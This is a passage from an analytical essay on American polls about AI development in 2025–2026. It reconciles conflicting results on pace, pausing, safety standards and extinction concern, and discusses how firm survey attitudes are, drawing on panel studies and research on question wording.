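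| Poll | Date, 2026 | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll reported by Gold | Published 16 September | Voters | Speed | Half say too fast |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, online and by telephone | Speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Policy | More for slowing than for stopping |
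| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Policy, four options | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% other or no answer |
| Poll reported by Common Dreams | Published 10 September | Voters | Policy, one bill | 68% in support |
| Bryson Gillette | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | One technology | 58% opposed |

### Which results really conflict

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting companies to stop, so the 64% who said "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll doesn't conflict with the 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's. The 64% is closer to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies either to stop or to slow down. The 13-point gap could come from the samples or the wording. Judging the present pace also differs from choosing a future one, since someone who thinks the pace is about right may still see little harm in more caution.

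Many voters could also oppose superintelligence even if few want to stop AI development. A voter might want companies to keep improving medical software and chatbots but never build a machine that outthinks everyone. Some of the 58% may have objected only to companies building superintelligence.

The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill is harder to reconcile with the 58% who opposed companies building superintelligence. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence should also oppose companies building it, so opposition should be at least as high as support for a ban. But the bill combined the ban with a pause, and some voters may have supported it mainly for the pause or because they like Sanders. The two polls also used different samples, so inconsistent opinions may not explain any of the 10-point difference.

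The two polls on speed do conflict. Both asked in the same month whether AI was moving too fast, and 64% said it was in one poll, compared with about 50% in the other. Chance can't explain a gap of about 14 points, because the margin of error on the difference would have been about 7.5 points even if the voters' poll had interviewed only 200 people. One poll covered adults and the other voters, but voters would have to differ greatly from other adults to produce this gap. The answer options or the questions asked beforehand may have contributed.

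Results by age seem to conflict too. Fortune reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over in AP-NORC's poll. In June, the AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Both results could be right if young people are both more excited about AI and more worried about its speed. But the institute used volunteers from web panels and AP-NORC used a probability-based panel, so one of the polls may have a less representative sample of young people.

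### How "slow down" takes answers from both sides

The number of options affects how many people choose to stop. In an invented example, 100 people each have an ideal pace of AI development, where 0 means a complete stop and 100 means today's pace:

- 30 people want a pace of 10.
- 25 people want a pace of 35.
- 22 people want a pace of 60.
- 23 people want a pace of 95.

Everyone picks the available answer that is closest to their ideal.

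| Answers offered | Stop | Slow down | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or carry on | 55 | Not offered | 45 |
| Stop, slow down to half today's pace, or carry on | 30 | 47 | 23 |
| Stop, slow down to 80% of today's pace, or carry on | 55 | 22 | 23 |

When the only answers are "stop" and "carry on", a majority chooses "stop". Adding "slow down to half today's pace" draws 25 people from "stop" and 22 from "carry on", so support for stopping falls to 30% even though no one has changed their mind. If "slow down" means only a slight reduction, it draws nobody from "stop", because people who want a pace of 35 are closer to stopping (0) than to the slight reduction (80). If the pollster doesn't say how much slower, respondents have to decide for themselves.

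The second row matches Quinnipiac's result if everyone in the remaining 23% was content to carry on, but many other sets of opinions would also match it. A two-way question between stopping and carrying on could have found anywhere from 30% for stopping, if all of the 47% who chose slowing down preferred carrying on, to 77%, if they all preferred stopping. We can't tell from the poll where in that range the answer lies.

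This helps reconcile Quinnipiac's 30% with the 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill. Someone whose first choice is a slowdown may still support a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it. If voters and other adults had the same views, and only people who wanted to stop or slow down supported the bill, about four in five of the "slow down" group would have had to back it, which is a high share but not an implausible one. The 2023 polls on a six-month pause also offered no slowdown option, and most respondents supported the pause.

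Americans have supported both policies when a pollster asked about them separately. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until companies could prove it safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. If the institute had made respondents choose between the two policies, at least one of the majorities would have been smaller.

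A headline can also group people who choose a middle option with either side. Quinnipiac's results can be reported as 77% wanting to stop or slow AI, or as at least two-thirds not choosing to stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's question about state laws, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them. The institute reported that a combined 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Someone who prefers national rules could instead add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% didn't want states to set their own rules indefinitely.

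Quinnipiac's first option would have companies stop only until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, which could take weeks or decades. A person who expects a short delay may see little difference between stopping and slowing down. Quinnipiac didn't offer an option to stop for good, which would probably have attracted fewer people.

### When slowing down is not a cost

In the same poll, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. On another question, which mentioned no drawback, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. The 5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of mentioning a slowdown, since people can think guardrails are important and still oppose a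 particular requirement.

Mentioning a slowdown was also a weak test of whether people would make sacrifices for the standards, because most respondents wanted a slowdown. At least 63% of adults backed the standards and also chose to stop or slow down AI development. For them, slower development was probably a further reason to support the standards. At least 9% backed the standards without choosing to stop or slow down, and some of them may have accepted slower progress as a drawback. The 86% support is therefore much weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than it appears.

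Other polls have mentioned drawbacks that more people would regret. The Fox News question that Balara reported in December 2025 mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), people chose whether to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs, or to create it quickly, even if this led to mistakes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* contrasts strict regulation because of AI's risks with minimal regulation to promote innovation.

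| Poll | Cautious answer | Cost, or appeal of the alternative | Chose caution | Chose the alternative | Caution among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Require safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
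| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focus on safety review | AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slowly, right the first time | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation | Innovation | 59% | 25% | 70% |

Support for caution was about 6 points lower in the Fox News poll than in Quinnipiac's, or about 11 points lower among people who took a side. This gap doesn't show how many people the China argument persuades, because the polls also differed in other ways. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between two approaches, whereas Quinnipiac asked adults to support or oppose one requirement. People may also want safety standards more than they want a careful approach, whatever the trade-off. The alternatives in the last column's lower rows were attractive in their own right, while the only alternative in Quinnipiac's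 question was to reject the standards.

A warning about China can also mean different things to different people. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said they were equal and a third weren't sure. The phrase "stay ahead" in the Fox News question implies an American lead that few people believe in. Someone who thinks China is already in front might take the question as a call to catch up, or might conclude that there is no lead to protect. "Even if the United States falls behind China" would pose a similar problem for a different group of people.

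Many Americans also rate competition with China as less important than safety. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune. But people rated the two goals separately and didn't have to choose between them.

An agreement with other countries might avoid that choice, but voters disagree about seeking one. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured independence. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. The mention of allies may have made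 the idea more appealing, and respondents to the institute's poll could also say they weren't sure.

A split-sample experiment could measure how mentioning each drawback changes support. Quinnipiac could keep its question about safety standards and randomly vary only the ending, which would mention no drawback, slower development, delayed medical advances or a Chinese lead. With 1,000 people per version and support near 86%, the margin of error on each comparison would be about 3 points.

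### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

Large majorities already thought AI was moving too fast before the warnings, so the warnings may not explain the results of these polls, even though the polls followed them closely. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, and in March Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people on web panels about the pace of AI.

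| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those who took a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported | 65% |

In May, between the last two of these polls, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The earlier results ranged from 57% to 71%, and AP-NORC's 64% is the midpoint of that range.

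The one-point rise from Pew's poll to AP-NORC's may overstate the effect of the warnings. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, so it probably didn't offer "not sure". Leaving out that option normally raises the shares giving other answers. If AP-NORC had offered it, the share saying "too fast" would probably have been 64% or lower, so any increase since February was probably small. Among people who took a view, the share was 10 points lower in September than in February, but this comparison may understate concern in September. People who are unsure may say "about right" when they have to choose, which would lower the share without anyone becoming less worried.

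AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI in the United States, which could have reminded people of China and made them less inclined to call the pace too fast. Because the polls used different panels and questions, a modest change in opinion could easily have gone unnoticed. Pew could find out more by repeating its February question unchanged.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without being pessimistic about it. In the Economist and YouGov poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, so at least 20% thought AI was moving too fast without saying they were pessimistic. Quinnipiac University asked a different question in March, and a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, an answer that people pleased with the pace could also give.

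Quinnipiac University asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life, and the answers changed little. But the warnings were about catastrophe, not daily life, so they could have changed opinion about human survival without affecting answers to this question.

In September, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on 18 September that a Politico poll had also found that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity.

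Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than the share YouGov found in the spring to be concerned that AI would end the human race (45%). The warnings could account for some of the gap, but when YouGov used its usual wording in September, both liberals and conservatives were still well below 73%. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and this milder wording, much like Monmouth's in 2023, probably explains part of the difference.

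Even so, concern about survival didn't lead most people to favour stopping AI. Since 73% were concerned and 30% chose to stop, at least 43% of adults were concerned but did not choose to stop, including at least 8% who were *very* concerned. Some may have thought a slowdown would be enough, while others may have doubted that a stop was possible or considered the danger remote.

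## How firm the attitudes behind the answers are

People who worry about human survival but don't want companies to stop developing AI may have thought both views through, or they may have come up with each answer on the spot. The percentages look the same either way, so researchers need other evidence of how firm an attitude is, such as whether people give the same answer months later, how certain they say they are and how much they know about AI.

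### Three readings of a wording effect

Some respondents may have no view, as Converse thought, and make up an answer from whatever is in the question. The evidence for this is strongest on extinction. When researchers asked Americans for possible causes of extinction, only about 7% named AI, so many people may first consider the idea when a pollster raises it. The college graduates whose median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million can't have had a firm number in mind.

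People may instead have real reasons on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman argued, and the question may affect which ones they think of. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 9% mentioned progress and 13% mentioned dangers, including 3% who thought of AI taking over or ending the world. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who mentioned progress scored 0.39 points higher than similar people who didn't, and people who mentioned dangers scored 0.26 points lower. Their attitudes could have determined what came to mind, rather than the reverse. But Brewer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a technology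 out of control.

People may also know which side they are on without having an exact number or policy in mind. In every version of the 2023 pause question, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, although support ranged from 51% to 69%. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Survey Results*, found a similar pattern over time. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of Americans who agreed that AI requires careful management rose from 83% to 91%, while the share who *totally* agreed rose from 52% to 71%. A large majority took the same side both times, and the biggest change was in how strongly they agreed. (The researchers acknowledge that the statement invites agreement.)

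| Reading | The same person, asked again | Certainty | People who know more | What wording can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | Often gives a different answer | Low | Much less affected by wording | Anything, including which side leads |
| Mixed considerations | Changes when other reasons come to mind | Varies | Still affected if they are torn | The answers of people who are torn |
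| Firm side, loose number | Stays on the same side but gives a different number | High about the side, low about the number | Affected when the question asks for a number | The size of a lead, but seldom who leads |

A person's attitudes can be firmer on some questions than on others. For example, someone can have a firm view on regulation but none on the odds of extinction.

### Steady totals

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% expected more good than harm and 13% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac said these views had changed little since March, even though the September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

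Rethink Priorities found worry about AI almost as steady between April and early June 2023, even though the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction just before the June poll. The share of US adults who didn't worry about AI at all in their daily lives went from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount went from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen adult from the June poll would be more worried than one from the April poll 52% of the time (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no change.

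Overall survey results can stay level for years. In Pew's August 2023 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and TechSpot (2026) reports the same share in 2026.

A steady total doesn't show that individuals have steady views. Suppose that nobody in Quinnipiac's poll had an opinion and that everyone answered by chance, with a probability of 0.53 for "more harm", 0.34 for "more good" and 0.13 for no opinion. The probability that a person would give the same answer twice is then

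0.53² + 0.34² + 0.13² ≈ 0.41

About 59% of people would change their answer between March and September, but the totals would look about the same as if nobody had.

Changes within one group can be hard to see in the overall result. Echelon Insights found that optimism about AI had risen sharply since July 2023 among voters with a college degree, but not among other voters.

A change in the overall percentages doesn't show that attitudes are weak, either. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and a similar number in summer 2023, after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" for making decisions rose from 23% to 30%. Both groups read the same definition of AI, so a new definition can't explain the rise. People with well-considered views may have had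 good reason to revise them after seeing what the new systems could do.

### Asking the same people again

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can show how many of them change their answers. Brewer and colleagues reinterviewed 1,205 of their respondents about six months after the first survey. They measured support for AI by averaging answers to three questions, on developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI (reverse-scored). Average support rose from 2.57 to 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.

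Individuals' scores changed much more than the average did. Among people who were alike in the other characteristics measured, two who differed by one point in March differed by only about half a point in the autumn. The March score and those characteristics together explained 48.5% of the variation in autumn scores, so the correlation between March and autumn scores was at most √0.485, or about 0.70. Given how widely scores varied in each survey, individual changes had a standard deviation of at least 0.77 points, more than eight times the change in the average.

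Some of that movement was noise. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* explains that an unusually extreme answer can come from a misreading or a slip, in which case the next answer will look like a move towards the middle. The consistency of answers to Brewer and colleagues' three questions suggests that about a fifth of the variation in each survey was error. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.70 to about 0.89. Most people are therefore unlikely to be guessing when they say how much they support AI in general, because guesses made six months apart would be unrelated.

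People are also fairly consistent on other subjects over shorter periods. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated respondents with real ones, reports that 8.1% of real people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale when they answered again ten days later. If people had been guessing, were equally likely to choose either side of the scale, and had no neutral option, about half of the answers would have crossed it.

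Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, repeatedly asked a Dutch panel during 2023 whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better, and whether it would have no effect on society or a large one. Answers to the first question were more stable. Someone who was one standard deviation above average on that question was predicted to be 0.75 standard deviations above average in the next survey, compared with 0.51 for the second question.

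This is what we would expect if people held firm views on "worse or better" but were less sure about the size of the effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap shrinks to 0.65 against 0.52 once the model accounts for characteristics such as age, education and media use. The model also estimates lasting differences between people separately. These were close to zero for "worse or better" but not for size, so 0.51 probably understates how consistent people were about size.

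Neither panel asked about extinction, the subject on which people seem most likely to make up an answer on the spot. The 2023 survey by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues included 775 Americans who had also taken part in 2018, but the preliminary results don't show how many of them changed their answers.

### Certainty before and after a talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for about 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 respondents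 and the second had 113, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 people who took both.

Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They then rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose for 35% of attendees, fell for 8% and stayed the same for the rest.

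The same people seemed much surer about priorities. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, including 73% who agreed strongly. After the talk, 96% agreed, including 85% who agreed strongly. At least 56% must therefore have agreed strongly before the talk without being very confident in their own estimate of the risk, which is the most direct evidence that people can hold a firm position on the risk while being unsure how large it is. But the survey didn't ask how confident they were about the priority, and an audience that had come to hear about extinction is a poor guide to public opinion.

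The estimates moved most among people who said they had known little about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

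Only two experts lowered their estimates, too few to show a trend. The difference between the other groups is harder to dismiss as chance, and familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. Familiar attendees may have had firmer views. They may also have heard Soares's arguments before, which would have given them less reason to change their estimates even if their views were weak.

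Another problem is that the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known very little beforehand, while someone who had learned nothing new may have felt well informed. This could explain some of the pattern in the table.

Confidence also rose most among people with little familiarity, by 0.80 points on the five-point scale, but greater certainty doesn't necessarily make a view more durable. In Haddock and Rothman's *Forming Judgement of Attitude Certainty, Intensity, and Importance*, people listed either three or seven arguments about doctor-assisted suicide. Those with moderate views then reported more certainty if they had listed three arguments for their own side, which is easy, or seven for the other side, which is hard. They apparently took the ease or difficulty of the task as a sign of how sure they were.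 Someone who has just listened to an hour of arguments about extinction can easily recall a few, and may feel more confident as a result.

A second survey some months later would show whether the changes lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which studied persuasion on other subjects, found that AI's effect on participants' attitudes had shrunk to 14% of its original size when they were contacted again. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The Harvard attendees may also have felt some pressure to give higher estimates straight after the talk, although they answered anonymously.

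Even lasting certainty may not keep an attitude from changing. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies an attitude's main effect instead of always making the attitude stronger. If so, a person who is certain of having mixed feelings about AI could still be easy to sway.

### Do people who know more shift less?

Wording effects also appear among people who know a lot about AI, which is the best evidence against the idea that they come mainly from people with no view. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecast for machines doing every task was twice as far away in one question format as in the other. Expertise may still have reduced the effect, but the survey can't show whether it did, because AI Impacts didn't put the same questions to the public. Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience in AI used both formats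 with both groups, but it found no format effect, so it can't show whether expertise reduces one.

The available experiments don't show whether wording has more effect on members of the public who know less about AI. YouGov's test of the pause question had about 333 people per version, far too few to compare informed and uninformed respondents. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* recorded how familiar its participants were with AI and published their individual answers, so other researchers could check whether human-like language had more effect on those who knew less.

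Knowing more about AI might not make ordinary respondents less sensitive to question wording. In their review of public opinion, Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about particular risks or uses. Learning about AI can therefore give a person more reasons for both optimism and concern, and a question that mentions medicine could bring different reasons to mind than one that mentions surveillance.

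To test this, a pollster would need a large sample and would need to measure people's knowledge before showing them different versions of a question. With 500 people per version, the margin of error on a wording effect is about 6 points. If half of each group knows a lot about AI and half knows little, the margin on the difference between the wording effects for high-knowledge and low-knowledge people is about 12 points. Reducing that margin to 6 points would take four times as many people.

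### Why certain people shift too

In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found that people's answers about how strongly they felt about an issue, how important it was to them or how certain they were did not reliably distinguish those affected by a question's wording, format or order from those who weren't. They ran 27 experiments within US telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984, varying the questions and then asking about one of these aspects of people's attitudes. Early pollsters had assumed that strong convictions protect people from the effects of wording.

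Abortion is a useful comparison with AI because it was a familiar issue on which many people had firm views. Americans were less likely to say that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion if they had just answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. Krosnick and Schuman measured the size of this order effect in four surveys:

| Survey | Shift among people certain of their view | Shift among less certain people |
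|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | 10.1 points | 28.1 points |
| January 1981 | 15.1 points | 17.8 points |
| October 1981 | 7.6 points | 12.1 points |
| July 1983 | 25.0 points | 22.0 points |

In the three later surveys, certainty reduced the order effect only slightly. The average shift was 15.9 points among people who were certain and 17.3 points among the rest. The 1979 result alone would suggest a much larger reduction. Americans could have had real opinions about abortion and still shifted this much. The question about a birth defect gave them a serious case to compare with, and not wanting another child may then have seemed a weaker reason for an abortion.

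Whether less certain people shift more can also depend on how researchers measure the shift. In one experiment, interviewers asked whether US oil would run out in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25, and varied which possibility they read first. Among people who were very certain of their answer, 7.8% expected oil to run out when that possibility came first and 16.7% when it came last. Among less certain people, the shares were 28.7% and 47.0%. In percentage points, the shift was about twice as large among the less certain. But the odds of expecting oil to run out rose by a similar factor in both groups, 2.4 among the very certain and 2.2 among the less certain.

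Krosnick and Schuman used a scale based on odds because percentages near zero can't fall much further. On that scale, certainty made no difference. The gap in percentage points was 9.4, with a margin of error of about 13, so it isn't conclusive either.

A small wording effect is an equally poor guide to how firm attitudes are. When YouGov told people that critics thought the pause letter overstated the risks, support fell by only one point. Respondents may have had settled views, or the sentence about critics may have given them nothing new to think about.

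Researchers have since looked for better measures of strength. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, measured it in several ways three weeks before one of their experiments, so that the experiment couldn't affect how strong people said their views were. Unlike Krosnick and Schuman, they concluded that strength matters. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, also considered how quickly people answered and how extreme their views were, and combined several measures into one index. Stability is also hard to predict from a single measure. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, describe earlier evidence that mixed feelings or certainty predict stability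 as inconsistent.

Pollsters could do something similar with AI risk at little extra cost. An online survey can record how long each person takes to answer, and a pollster with a standing panel can ask the same people again a few weeks later. If people's estimates of extinction risk changed a lot between the two surveys while their views on regulation stayed the same, that would be much better evidence than a wording experiment could provide that they hold firm views on regulation but are unsure of their risk estimates.
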